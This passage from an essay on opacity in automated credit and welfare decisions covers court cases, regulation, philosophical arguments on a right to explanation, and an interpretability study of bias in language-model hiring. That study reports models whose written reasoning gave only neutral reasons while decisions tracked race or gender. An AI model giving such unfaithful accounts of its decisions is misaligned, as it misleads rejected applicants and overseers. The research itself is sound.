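The blog post *the pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that descriptions like those of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't provide understanding. Readers can't trace which part of the activity led to a given sentence, and the model that writes the description can hallucinate thoughts the other model never had. Suppose such a system reports that the lender's model "considers the applicant unreliable because of a missed payment". If the lender's staff believe this without checking it, they are relying on a second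 opaque model to explain the first.

An explanation can be transparent even if its source is opaque. Pupils can learn long division without knowing anything about their teacher's brain, because they can work through the steps and check the answers themselves. An engineer with access to the weights could test the report about the applicant by suppressing the pattern for the missed payment and seeing whether the decision changes. If the engineer can then predict what the model will do with other files without asking the explaining system again, the opacity has decreased.

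This becomes harder as the number of explanations grows. If an AI system describes 10,000 steps in the lender's model and engineers have time to test 200, they must rely on the system's track record for the other 9,800. A good record may justify their trust, as Durán and Formanek argue it does for computer simulations. But the engineers still have to trust the system about the untested steps, much as an applicant has to trust the lender.

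## What kept real people from understanding a refused loan or benefit?

Courts, regulators and journalists have examined several systems that denied people credit or public support, or flagged them for investigation. In the best-documented cases, the people affected mostly faced secrecy or officials who couldn't explain their own software. The systems in these cases were much simpler than a language model.

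### What lenders and agencies use

Many lenders score applicants with a table like the points lender's, but they usually calculate the points by *logistic regression* instead of choosing them by hand. This statistical method gives each input a weight, so that the weighted sum predicts the logarithm of the odds that a borrower will repay. The lender then turns the odds into a score:

score = A + B × ln(odds)

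The lender picks B so that a fixed number of points doubles the odds. If 20 points double them, B is 20 / ln 2, or about 29. The applicant in the running example loses 35 points for a missed payment, which divides the estimated odds of repayment by 2^(35/20), or about 3.4. Odds of 30 to 1 with a clean record would fall to about 9 to 1. Although the regression sets the points, anyone with the table can still redo the sum.

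Some lenders and agencies combine hundreds of decision trees, which can capture interactions that a points table misses. Banks have used neural networks for decades to spot fraudulent card payments, while language models are more recent. Benefit agencies often use rules that programmers have translated from legislation.

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulate British finance, survey firms about AI every two years. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports that 75 per cent of firms in the third survey used AI, up from 58 per cent in 2022. Foundation models, the large general-purpose models that include language models, made up 17 per cent of uses. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *FCA and Bank of England release insights on use of AI* (2024), 55 per cent of uses involved automated decision-making.

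None of these figures measures how many people have been refused a loan by a language model. The 118 firms came from across the financial sector, according to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*, and firms use AI for many things besides lending. The Bank's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, a reply to a parliamentary committee, describes AI adoption as still moving into credit risk assessment. The Bank planned a fourth survey for 2026.

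In the third survey, 46 per cent of respondents said they only partly understood the AI they used. techUK's *New findings from BoE and FCA survey on AI adoption* reports that this was a particular problem at firms relying on other companies' systems. Such systems made up a third of all uses, up from 17 per cent in 2022. Finextra also links their growth to the lack of understanding.

Models bought from vendors are therefore part of the reason, though the survey can't show how large a part. A firm may understand such a model poorly because the vendor withholds its workings or doesn't understand them either. A contract could fix only the first problem. The survey also relies on firms' own judgments of how well they understand their models, and a firm that claims complete understanding may mean only that it knows what the model is for.

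### A phone contract for €10 a month

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, known as CK in the judgment, because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her as insufficiently creditworthy. Her case led to the Court of Justice of the European Union's ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) on what companies must explain about such assessments.

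The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Dun & Bradstreet sent CK a score and told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her equal weight. It refused to tell her more, claiming that the rest was a trade secret. In October 2019 an Austrian court found that this information was not enough for her to understand how the company had reached the score.

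That decision became final, but the company told her nothing more, and the city authority responsible for enforcing it decided that the company had already done its duty. CK sued again, and the Viennese court noticed that the information she had received showed very good credit standing, although the actual assessment had led to the refusal. The company had apparently explained a different calculation from the one used against her.

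An expert appointed by the Viennese court listed what CK would need at a minimum, including the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The company would also have to supply a list of the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check its account. The judgment doesn't name the type of model, but the expert's list would suit a points table well.

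The Court of Justice of the European Union held that CK had a "genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result. The company had to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, concisely and clearly enough for her to understand which of her data it had used. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court added that complex processing doesn't excuse a company from this duty.

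The judges suggested that the Viennese court could find the standard met if the company told CK how much a change in her data would have changed the result. The points lender could write, "With a clean payment record, your score would have been 630 and we would have accepted you." The lender that uses a language model could write a similar letter after running the file again with a clean payment record, without knowing the model's internal steps.

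It is less clear whether such a letter always describes the procedure "actually applied", since it arguably reports only what the model would have done with another file. The judges left that assessment to the national court. They probably did not have the activity inside a network in mind, because they emphasized explanations that the person can use. They treated the accuracy of the data separately. A person can use the GDPR's general right of access to check the entries in their own file, which would expose a falsely recorded missed payment.

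The court ruled that a company can't withhold information just by claiming it is a trade secret. The company must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied people access if it would compromise a trade secret, and the court held that EU law doesn't allow such a blanket exclusion.

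CK's problem was therefore opacity from secrecy. The litigation revealed the mismatch between her score and her refusal and established what the company owed her. But the judgment didn't reveal the scoring method, and it came more than five years after the first Austrian court found in her favour.

Under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, people significantly affected by certain decisions can also ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the part a high-risk AI system played and of the main elements of the decision. The Act classes most credit scoring and many decisions about public benefits as high-risk uses. The right isn't limited to fully automated decisions, so it could help an applicant refused by a clerk who had consulted a model. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

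The Digital Omnibus amendments entered into force in July 2026, as The National Law Review reported that month. They postponed the duties for high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act from those duties, so it is unclear whether a refused applicant could use it sooner. The article may have little practical use before then, because it covers only systems that count as high-risk.

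### The reasons in an American refusal letter

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required American lenders that refuse a consumer credit to state their specific reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender can't give "you did not reach the required score" as a reason. According to the regulation's official commentary, the lender must cite factors it actually scored, can't leave out a principal one, and is unlikely to help the applicant by listing more than four.

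The commentary also describes ways to pick the reasons from a scoring system. In one, the lender compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who scored at or just above the pass mark, and gives the factors with the largest shortfalls as the reasons. The averages below are invented, and they add up to 622 when the 500 starting points are included.

| Input | Applicant's points | Average just above the pass mark | Shortfall |
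|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 10 | 35 | 25 |
| Card balance | 30 | 40 | 10 |
| Income | 40 | 35 | None |
| Time at address | 15 | 12 | None |

The points lender would list the payment record first and the card balance second. This would direct the applicant to the false entry, but the letter wouldn't have to say how many points the applicant lost for either input, or even in what way each counted against them. The commentary allows a lender to write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant lived there too briefly. It also requires the lender to state the true reason even when an applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. These American rules therefore require lenders to name the pattern they used, but not to show the applicant that it is real.

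The comparison is harder for the lender that uses a tree-based model, because how much a missed payment counts against an applicant depends on the card balance. The payment record therefore has no single value to compare with an average. Regulation B permits other methods that give similar results, and a lender could use a tool that estimates each input's contribution. As in the weighted-sum example, such an estimate can mislead the applicant about what would have changed the decision.

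In a May 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency that enforces the Act, told lenders that they still had to give reasons even if their technology was too complex or opaque for them to identify those reasons. It warned that explanations produced after the fact only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to check those approximations. In a second circular, in September 2023, it told lenders not to tick the nearest entry on a standard form if the real reason was something else.

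Circulars are guidance, which the Bureau can withdraw without Congress changing the law. It withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so the current status of both circulars needs checking. The duty to give specific and accurate reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, so it doesn't depend on the circulars.

A separate statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, helps with the error in the running example. A lender that refuses someone because of a credit report must name the agency that supplied it. The applicant can then get a free copy of the report and dispute the false entry without knowing anything about the scoring model.

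### Spain's discount for electricity bills

Spain gives vulnerable households a discount on electricity called the *bono social*. Applicants send their details to an electricity company, which enters them in BOSCO, the government's software. BOSCO checks whether the applicant qualifies and shows the company the result. The company has to follow it, so BOSCO in effect determines who gets the discount.

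Spain's Supreme Court described this process in *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025). BOSCO returns a reason only when it can't complete the check. In an ordinary refusal, the company sees that the applicant doesn't qualify but not which requirement they failed. The court thought this might be reasonable for the company, which has no need to see a household's private data, but noted that applicants had no other way to find out why they were refused.

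Civio's *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019) reported that only 1.1 million of 5.5 million potential beneficiaries were receiving the discount, although the previous government had expected 2.5 million. Civio, a Spanish non-profit that monitors public institutions, blamed faulty software, a complicated application process and a lack of information about rejections, so its figures don't show how many people lost the discount because of errors in BOSCO.

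Civio asked for BOSCO's documents and source code in 2018. In February 2019 Spain's transparency council ordered the ministry to release the technical specification and test results but allowed it to withhold the code. Civio reported that year that BOSCO was rejecting eligible people, as it recounts in *Towards transparency of automated decisions*. It later told the courts that the program had wrongly refused widows and had required large families to give a form of consent that the rules didn't mention. Spain's Supreme Court recorded these claims but didn't rule on whether they were true.

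Two lower courts sided with the government, which argued that the code was its intellectual property and that releasing it would endanger security. An official from the ministry that ran the system said an attacker could search the code for unknown weaknesses and use them to reach sensitive data, such as whether an applicant had a disability or had suffered domestic violence. The National Cryptologic Centre, a state security body, also warned that disclosing source code makes any program's weaknesses more serious.

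Spain's Supreme Court accepted in September 2025 that the government owned the code and that disclosure carried some risk. But every program carries that risk, so if it were enough to justify a refusal, no one could obtain source code under the transparency law. The judges noted that outside experts can also find weaknesses the owner has missed, and that Spain had published the code of its COVID-19 contact-tracing app. Copyright mattered less because a public body had created the program for a public purpose and wasn't competing in a market. A promise of confidentiality could reduce the remaining risk.

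The government had also argued that a description of how BOSCO worked was enough. The judges disagreed, because only the program itself would show exactly whether its instructions matched the law. They added that no independent authority checked such programs, and that a program repeats any mistake in every similar case.

This is close to Creel's distinction between algorithm and code. BOSCO's intended rules were public, since they were in the legislation, but the code was secret. Nobody outside the government could therefore check whether the programmers had translated the legislation correctly. Few applicants could have read the code even if it had been published, but Civio had the expertise to examine it for them.

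The order still wouldn't explain any particular refusal. A widow who is refused could learn from Civio that the code treats some widows wrongly, but she would need the details BOSCO used in her case to know whether this happened to her. The judgment gives Civio the code but doesn't create a way for applicants to get the reasons for their own refusals.

Civio won the case, and the ruling removed the legal justification for keeping the code secret, but Civio had not received the code by the end of 2025. Vink (2026), in *Hidden automated decisions for social services*, describes Civio's plan to file new requests about other public algorithms and to challenge administrations that don't comply with the ruling.

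### Home care in Arkansas

Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas used their judgement to decide how many hours of home care disabled people received under Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. That year the state began having nurses fill in a long questionnaire, and a computer program used the answers to sort each person into a group with a set number of hours.

The journalist Colin Lecher described the results in The Verge in 2018. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had been getting 56 hours of care a week, and the program cut this to 32 although her condition hadn't improved. Nurses could tell patients little except that the computer had set the new number.

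The program applied written rules to about 60 of the patient's symptoms and other characteristics. People could understand such a process, but patients had no usable account of the rules, and the nurses couldn't give them one. Mann and colleagues' *epistemic dependence* fits this better than any of Burrell's forms of opacity, because the nurses relied on the agency, the agency relied on a software vendor, and the vendor relied on rules that researchers had designed.

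Legal Aid of Arkansas sued on behalf of patients, and the litigation forced the state to reveal how the system worked. The vendor's version of the program turned out not to account properly for diabetes. It also handled cerebral palsy incorrectly, which affected hundreds of people and mostly reduced their hours. These mistakes were in the code, so a person who knew only the published rules couldn't have found them.

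Nurses also sometimes entered misleading answers. One assessor recorded that a patient had no foot problems because the patient was an amputee. Even a perfect program would have used that answer wrongly, and inspecting its rules would not have revealed the mistake.

In May 2018, a state judge stopped Arkansas from using the system on procedural grounds, because the agency had adopted it without giving the public proper notice. Patients had been asking for two years why their hours had fallen, and the evidence that the lawyers gathered showed some of them that the cause was an error.

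The case suggests that simple rules are not always transparent. Brant Fries, the researcher behind the original rules, told Lecher that people would have to trust that clever people had worked out the right method. Fries could presumably have explained each rule. A more readable program wouldn't have settled the institutional questions of whether the state owed patients that explanation and who should have given it.

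### Welfare investigations in Rotterdam

From 2017 to 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a model to rank people on welfare by the estimated risk that they were breaking the rules. Officials used the ranking to choose people to investigate. The model didn't refuse or stop anyone's benefits, but an investigation could lead officials to cut a payment or demand money back. People could go through an intrusive investigation without knowing that officials had chosen them because of the ranking.

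Reporters from the non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED published an investigation of the model in March 2023. They had used freedom of information law to obtain the code and eventually the trained model, and they also had data from its training. Journalists rarely get this much access. They could run the model on invented people and see how each detail affected the score.

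The model was similar to the tree lender's but larger, with 500 decision trees and 315 inputs. It was trained on data from 12,707 earlier investigations. The reporters found that being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch could raise a person's score. A person's command of Dutch is closely related to whether they or their parents were immigrants, so the city could disadvantage some ethnic groups without entering anyone's ethnicity into the model.

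They also discovered how the city had prepared its data. Caseworkers wrote comments about people, sometimes about matters as subjective as their appearance. An input based on a comment might record only that the comment existed, so praise and criticism counted the same. Anyone who saw only the input's name would have assumed that it reflected what the comment said.

Secrecy was the first barrier here, and disclosure removed it. The reporters then faced opacity from scale, because nobody could keep all 500 trees in mind. They ran tests to find out which details raised scores, much as the tree lender's engineers could rerun a file with a clean payment record. The tests established this, and the reporters didn't need a short description of how all the trees worked together.

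The tests had limits. Changing one detail at a time may miss the effect of combinations, such as the card balance and the missed payment, although the reporters could also compare whole profiles. A higher score for people who speak poor Dutch doesn't by itself show whether they break welfare rules more often, because the training data recorded what investigators had found among the people they chose to investigate. The rate of violations in that group may differ from the rate among everyone on welfare.

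Rotterdam had already stopped using the model in 2021, after the city's own auditors criticised it. Unlike a welfare recipient, the auditors and the reporters had access to the system and the time and skill to test it.

### Has a neural network's complexity ever been the barrier?

The four cases differ in almost every respect except that somebody was withholding information at the start.

| Case | Type of system | Main kind of opacity | What reduced it | What came to light |
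|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dun & Bradstreet, Austria | Credit score by an undisclosed formula | Secrecy | Court rulings, though they did not disclose the formula | The score the customer received did not match her refusal |
| BOSCO, Spain | Written rules in a program | Secrecy, and no reasons for individuals | Release of some documents, then an order to release the code | Alleged errors affecting widows and large families |
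| Home care, Arkansas | Written rules applied to a questionnaire | Lack of disclosure, and dependence on experts elsewhere | Evidence gathered through a lawsuit | Errors affecting people with diabetes or cerebral palsy |
| Welfare investigations, Rotterdam | 500 combined decision trees | Secrecy, then scale | Freedom of information requests and tests on the model | Higher scores for some groups, and comments stripped of their meaning |

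The complexity of a neural network did not keep anyone from understanding a decision in these cases, and there seems to be no well-documented refusal of a loan or benefit in which it did. Rotterdam's model comes closest, since it remained hard to follow even after disclosure, but it consisted of decision trees rather than a neural network.

One explanation is that such cases are rare. American lenders have a reason to avoid models whose decisions they can't explain, because any consumer they refuse is entitled to specific reasons, at least on request. Benefit agencies apply rules already set out in legislation, so they often don't need a trained model to decide who qualifies.

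The other explanation is that cases involving neural networks exist but nobody has documented them. Litigated and investigated cases are a selected sample, because somebody must first suspect that something is wrong and then find a lawyer or journalist who has years to spend on it. Freedom of information laws apply to public bodies, so a city's model is much easier to obtain than a private lender's. A mistake in a set of written rules is also easier to prove, because a lawyer can show where the rule differs from the legislation.

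An example with invented numbers shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose written rules cause 900 wrongful refusals and neural networks cause 100. If investigators uncover 5 per cent of the first group but only 0.5 per cent of the second, they will find about 45 cases involving written rules and, on average, half a case involving a network. Networks would then cause a tenth of the wrongful refusals but account for almost none of the known ones. Four cases, chosen because their records are unusually full, can't show whether networks cause that much harm or none at all.

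The cases are also old, so current court records contain little about systems that lenders have only recently begun to use. Seven years passed between Civio's request for BOSCO's code and the ruling in its favour. If someone challenged a language model's refusal of a loan or benefit today and the case took as long, the judgment would come in 2033.

The survey of British firms is more recent and doesn't depend on anyone suing. Almost half of its respondents said they only partly understood their own AI, which suggests that opacity affects some organisations as well as their customers. But the survey doesn't show whether any of those firms refused someone a loan for reasons nobody there could give.

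## Which kind of opacity matters to the person refused?

According to *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018), the builders of a scoring system ask whether it works as intended, while applicants are more likely to ask whether it treats them fairly and how they could succeed next time. A good answer to one of these questions may be useless for another, so the opacity that matters most to an applicant depends on what the applicant is trying to do.

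### Five aims and what each requires

An applicant may not know that a computer program was involved. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, distinguish secrecy about how a system works from secrecy about its existence. An American government committee declared in 1973 that the existence of a system for keeping personal records should never be secret. Many consumers still don't know about the scores that companies give them, often because the companies sell the scores to other businesses. An applicant who thinks a clerk made the decision might write back about their good character, which no points table measures. A sentence in the refusal letter saying that a program was used would end this kind of opacity without revealing anything about the algorithm, the code or the run.

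To correct an error, an applicant to any of the three lenders needs to see the data used in the run and find out where that data came from. The applicant needs to know the rule only to work out whether the correction is likely to change the result.

An applicant who wants a better result next time needs what Creel calls functional transparency, but only for files close to their own. Selbst and Barocas discuss a proposal that lenders report the smallest change that would have produced a different decision. A lender can find such changes by altering the file and running it again, but it has to choose how to measure "smallest". In the running example, paying down the card adds 25 points and correcting the payment record adds 35, so a lender that measured changes in points would mention only the card. It could instead look for the change that costs the applicant least, which would probably be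 the correction.

An applicant who wants to challenge the rule itself needs more information. Selbst and Barocas point out that even the scholars who proposed these "smallest change" explanations concede that a person contesting a decision probably needs to understand its logic. Knowing that a lower card balance would have secured the loan doesn't help the applicant argue about whether a missed payment should lower the score by 35 points. The applicant would need the rule, the lender's reasons for it and evidence about how borrowers with one missed payment have behaved.

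To show discrimination, the applicant usually needs to know what happened to other people. A complete record of one refusal can't show that the lender would have accepted the same file under another name. Somebody has to change the name and run the file again, or compare the decisions on many similar applications.

| Aim | What the applicant needs | Kind of transparency | In the invented refusal |
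|---|---|---|---|
| Learn that a program decided | A notice | Disclosure that the system exists | One sentence in the letter |
| Correct an error | The data about them and their source | Part of run transparency | The file and bank statements |
| Get a different result next time | Changes that would have reversed the decision | Part of functional transparency | A lower card balance or a clean record |
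| Challenge the rule | The rule, the reasons for it and evidence | Functional transparency and less link uncertainty | The 35-point deduction and figures on repayment |
| Show discrimination | Results for comparable people | Many runs, or a chance to test the model | The same file under different names |

The table leaves out structural transparency because applicants have no direct use for knowing which lines of code or which weights carry out a rule. It matters when the code is faulty, as Civio alleged of Spain's BOSCO program, but then an expert has to read it.

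### Rules that people can read but not justify

Selbst and Barocas adapt Burrell's taxonomy, calling opacity from scale *inscrutability*, and add a problem that can remain after people have overcome all the others. A model is *nonintuitive* if people can see which statistical relationships it uses but can't make sense of why they hold. For example, one company found that employees who had installed a web browser that didn't come with their computer stayed in their jobs longer. The rule is easy to understand, but it is hard to see what browsers have to do with keeping a job. The company's chief analytics officer suggested that installing a different browser is a sign of an informed consumer, which may or may not be the real reason.

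Selbst and Barocas argue that the main purpose of explanation in law is to let people judge decisions against standards such as the ban on discrimination. A description of a model's rules doesn't show whether those rules are justified, so people rely on intuition to decide. But companies value machine learning largely because it finds patterns that people wouldn't have thought of, and intuition is least helpful with those. Selbst and Barocas conclude that a readable model is necessary but not sufficient, and that companies should also keep records of how they developed the model, including the options they rejected and the constraints they faced.

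Their main example of intuition working well is a model that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die. It had learned that patients with asthma were at *lower* risk. Anyone who knows about the two diseases could see that this was misleading. Asthma patients monitored their breathing, so they came to hospital sooner, and doctors treated them more urgently. But if the model had linked skin cancer to a lower risk, a doctor couldn't easily have told whether that was a mistake or a discovery.

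Intuition can also make a false explanation convincing. Researchers used LIME to show that an image classifier distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. While writing their article, Selbst and Barocas disagreed about which animal had been in the snow until they checked the original paper, and they suspect that the explanation would have seemed just as plausible the other way round.

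Their objection resembles Sullivan's point about link uncertainty, but they add that even a real pattern may be an unacceptable basis for a decision.

Some legal scholars would avoid the problem by limiting models to inputs with an obvious connection to the outcome. Under one proposal, if an employer's model relies on musical taste and nobody can explain why that predicts job performance, a court should presume that musical taste stands in for membership of a legally protected group, unless the employer proves otherwise. Selbst and Barocas reply that some unknown characteristic might affect both musical taste and performance. A strict rule would then discard valid patterns and keep familiar but false ones.

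That is a good reason not to use intuition as a test of truth. A lender could still give up some accuracy for rules that applicants can argue about. The loss of accuracy may be modest in conventional credit scoring, where, as Selbst and Barocas note, experts usually choose inputs such as length of employment by hand. A language model that reads the whole file is different because it might respond to the applicant's wording or street name.

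Most people can imagine why someone who misses one payment might miss others, so counting the missed payment against the applicant makes intuitive sense. But intuition supports only the direction of the effect. Nobody can tell by intuition whether the deduction should be 35 points or 10, and at 10 the applicant would have got the loan.

### The ability to speak up for oneself

Vredenburgh, in *The Right to Explanation*, argues that people have a moral right to explanations from powerful institutions. She holds that a claim is a right if it protects an important and widespread interest from a real threat, does so better than the alternatives, and imposes a tolerable burden. The interest here is *informed self-advocacy*, for which people need to be able to tell decision-makers what matters to them, plan their behaviour to meet the rules, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and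 unfairness.

These abilities matter most in institutions that people can't realistically avoid and where some people have power over others. Opaque algorithms and opaque bureaucracies both threaten these abilities, because a person who doesn't know the rules can only guess what to change or whether to complain.

Vredenburgh thinks people who want to influence or challenge a rule need a *normative* explanation, which gives the rule and the main reasons for it. People planning ahead need a *causal* explanation, which combines the rule with general facts about what produces the outcome, such as what makes borrowers likely to repay. Both describe rules at a high level, so in Creel's terms Vredenburgh asks for functional transparency and doesn't require structural or run transparency.

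She defends this choice with the case of an Australian program that looked for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. It spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year's fortnights. Suppose a seasonal worker earned 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, and claimed benefits only while out of work. The program would assume the worker earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight and might demand money back. Once campaigners had publicised the general method, people could correct such mistakes without finding out how the program had handled their own cases.

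But those people already knew what they had earned and when. The applicant in the running example doesn't know that the file lists a missed payment. Someone who has always paid on time and reads that a missed payment lowers the score by 35 points will assume the deduction doesn't apply to them. So if people have a right to correct mistakes, they also need to see the data used in their own run. Vredenburgh could accept this without giving up her argument, since she already allows that loan decisions may call for more personal explanations in societies where credit strongly affects people's opportunities.

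A critic might say that people need only evidence of wrongdoing, which is easier to provide than an explanation. Kyle Behm applied for a series of low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013, and every employer rejected him after a personality test. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, used this information to file a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh replies that most people in Behm's position don't have a lawyer in the family. Someone who learns that an employer rejected them for a low credit score probably won't know that the employer was using it to measure trustworthiness, or that it may be a poor measure. Without the employer's reasons, they can't tell that they have grounds to complain.

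A summary simple enough for applicants may also be wrong about a complex model. Vredenburgh's answer depends on what is at stake. If a system distributes serious harms or things people are entitled to, and nobody can explain how to meet its rules, she thinks the institution shouldn't use it. For other benefits, she would accept more abstract explanations. She treats credit as an entitlement in American law, so her argument could rule out the lender's use of a language model altogether. Opacity from scale would then be a reason to choose another model, even if the applicant had no interest in neural networks.

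Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, reject a general right to explanation. They argue that an explanation is usually superfluous, impossible to obtain, or not the best way to secure what people really need. They grant that sometimes only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision about an individual, but think such cases are too rare and scattered to support a right. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, also thinks the usual motives for such a right require something difficult or impossible to extract from automated systems. She recommends judging the systems by their outcomes instead.

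The running example partly supports both sides. The applicant could find the false entry by requesting the file, without any explanation of the score. However, people seldom check records they have no reason to doubt, and a letter naming the payment record would give them a reason. Studying the lender's overall outcomes would be much less likely to expose one false entry.

### Planning around a hidden rule

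In *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, Vaassen (2022) argues that opacity can harm people even if a system is accurate and unbiased. People are autonomous partly because they can shape their lives through deliberate plans, such as studying for the right degree or driving carefully to keep their insurance cheap. Opaque systems undermine this autonomy because people can't plan for life-changing decisions about them without knowing which factors count.

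Vaassen imagines a program called GOV-1 that uses questionnaires to select people for all government jobs, and does so more reliably than any available alternative. Another system could double-check its decisions, and the government could take responsibility for them. Even so, people who didn't know what GOV-1 looked for couldn't prepare for a career in government.

He defines a system as opaque to someone to the extent that the person is not in a position to grasp the causal explanations of its outcomes. Roughly, one thing causally explains another if changing the first, while leaving other causes alone, goes with a change in the second or in its probability. Grasping the explanation doesn't require knowing the mechanism. For example, someone can understand that a volume switch makes the sound louder without knowing how the switch works.

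By Vaassen's argument, therefore, people need to know which factors led to a decision, but not the mechanism that produced it. The lender that uses a language model could meet much of his standard by rerunning the file with different entries and telling the applicant which changes affected the result.

Critics of transparency object that it holds computers to a higher standard than people, since nobody expects a hiring committee to describe what happened in its members' brains. Vaassen replies that he holds both to the same standard. A committee that tells a candidate "your references were unconvincing" gives the kind of explanation he wants from software. A committee that explains nothing threatens the candidate's autonomy just as an opaque program does.

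This reply works, but it supports only one of the applicant's five aims well, getting a different result next time. Selbst and Barocas worry that such advice takes the rules for granted and makes applicants responsible for adapting to them. Suppose a lender deducts points from anyone who has moved in the past two years. Telling a tenant to stay longer in one place reveals the factor and lets the tenant plan. But the rule may be unfair to people whose landlords make them move, and following the advice won't show that it is.

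None of these arguments requires an applicant to know the internal steps of a neural network. Those steps may matter more to what the lender owes the applicant. Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) argue in *What we owe to decision-subjects* that decision-makers owe people duties of consideration, which concern both what decision-makers know and what they do, and that automated systems sometimes violate these duties. If they are right, it may be wrong for a lender to refuse people without understanding what its model took into account, even if its refusal letters are helpful.

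### What a model's internals can add

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, who leads Anthropic, calls the inability to see inside models "literally a legal blocker" to some uses, such as mortgage assessments, which the law requires lenders to be able to explain. He also thinks companies avoid using AI in high-stakes finance because they can't set firm limits on its possible mistakes. He openly states that Anthropic has a commercial interest in interpretability and intends to use it to gain an advantage in industries where customers especially value explanations.

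His claim is plausible for a lender that can't otherwise tell which reasons are true. But a lender may already be able to find many of the reasons the law requires by changing details in the applicant's file and rerunning the model. Interpretability would help more with finding out what the model uses an input to indicate, which such tests don't show. If changing an applicant's street name reverses a refusal, the model might be using the street as a sign of local house prices or of race. A lender that reported "street address" would have named an input that made the difference without knowing what the model used it to indicate.

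In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) studied a similar problem in simulated hiring. They gave language models real résumés from people in information technology and changed the names to suggest that the candidate was black or white, male or female. The models decided whether to invite each candidate to an interview. Every prompt included one of four instructions warning against bias.

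In a simple version of the task, these warnings kept the gaps between groups close to zero. Karvonen and Marks then added realistic details, such as a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from a public careers page. In some tests they also told the models to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. Interview rates then differed between groups by up to 12 percentage points. One model, Mistral Small 24B, went from a gap of 2 points to 11. Whenever such gaps appeared, they favoured black candidates over white ones and women over men. Removing phrases about diversity from one company's description made little difference.

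To reduce the bias, Karvonen and Marks compared the models' average internal activity on short artificial texts about people from each group. The difference between two averages gives a direction that separates the groups, such as black and white. They then edited the models' activity with this formula:

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

Here v is the original activity at one token in one layer, u is the direction (scaled to length 1), v · u is the activity's position along u, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions. If one group averages 2 and the other averages 6, b is 4, and every activity moves to 4 along u, whether it started at 1 or 7. This removes the difference between the groups along that direction and leaves the rest of the activity unchanged. Karvonen and Marks made this change for race and gender at every token and in every layer.

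The gaps shrank to less than 2.5 points in every test and usually to less than 1. The models' scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The method requires access to a model's internals, so the researchers could try it only on four models with public weights, although the leading commercial models had shown similar bias.

Karvonen and Marks also tested résumés that omitted names but mentioned a college alumni group. Some models preferred candidates associated with Howard University or Morehouse College, two historically black institutions, to those associated with Georgetown or Emory. The colleges might also have suggested different levels of prestige, but the edit that Karvonen and Marks had built from other texts greatly reduced the gap. They consider this reduction their best evidence that the models were inferring race. It isn't conclusive, because the edited direction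 could include other things that the models associate with race. Still, the edit provided evidence about why the college mattered, whereas changing its name on the résumé could have shown only that it mattered.

In some tests, the models had to write out their reasoning before deciding. Karvonen and Marks searched this reasoning for mentions of race or gender in the tests that had produced significant gaps, and had GPT-4o review it too, but found none. They also examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's apparent race or gender changed. The model never mentioned either in its reasoning, so a rejected candidate who read the explanation would have found only neutral reasons.

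Karvonen and Marks found the bias by changing names and counting interviews, which anyone who can submit résumés to a model could do. They needed access to the models' internals to remove the bias and to get the evidence about colleges. They did not trace the steps by which a name affected a decision, so most of each model's workings remained opaque. The experiment was also simpler than real hiring, since it covered only two races and two genders, and most prompts lacked a detailed job description. Whether the same edit would remove bias from loan decisions remains to be tested.

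### Can an explanation make things worse?

A convincing but false explanation may leave an applicant worse off than no explanation. Vaassen cites research in which people trusted decisions more after receiving a plausible explanation. He also cites examples suggesting that transparency can make people overestimate a system's reliability. Selbst and Barocas describe the psychologist Tom Tyler's finding that people may accept an unfavourable result more readily if they think the procedure was fair. These findings concern trust and acceptance, and don't show that explanations help people understand a decision or overturn a wrong one.

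A neutral explanation like those in the hiring experiment could therefore persuade someone not to challenge a discriminatory refusal. Even accurate information can mislead if people see only part of it. Selbst and Barocas think interactive tools that let users change some details and see how their score changes work well for simple models. For complicated models, they think such tools may merely reassure people, because users tend to settle on the simplest rule that fits the few cases they tried.

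At the tree lender, changing the payment record from "missed" to "clean" raises the score by 35 points if the applicant's card balance is high, but by only 10 if it is low. An applicant with a high balance who tries this change in the tool would naturally conclude that a clean record is always worth 35 points, which is false even though every score the tool gave was correct.

### When an auditor understands on the applicant's behalf

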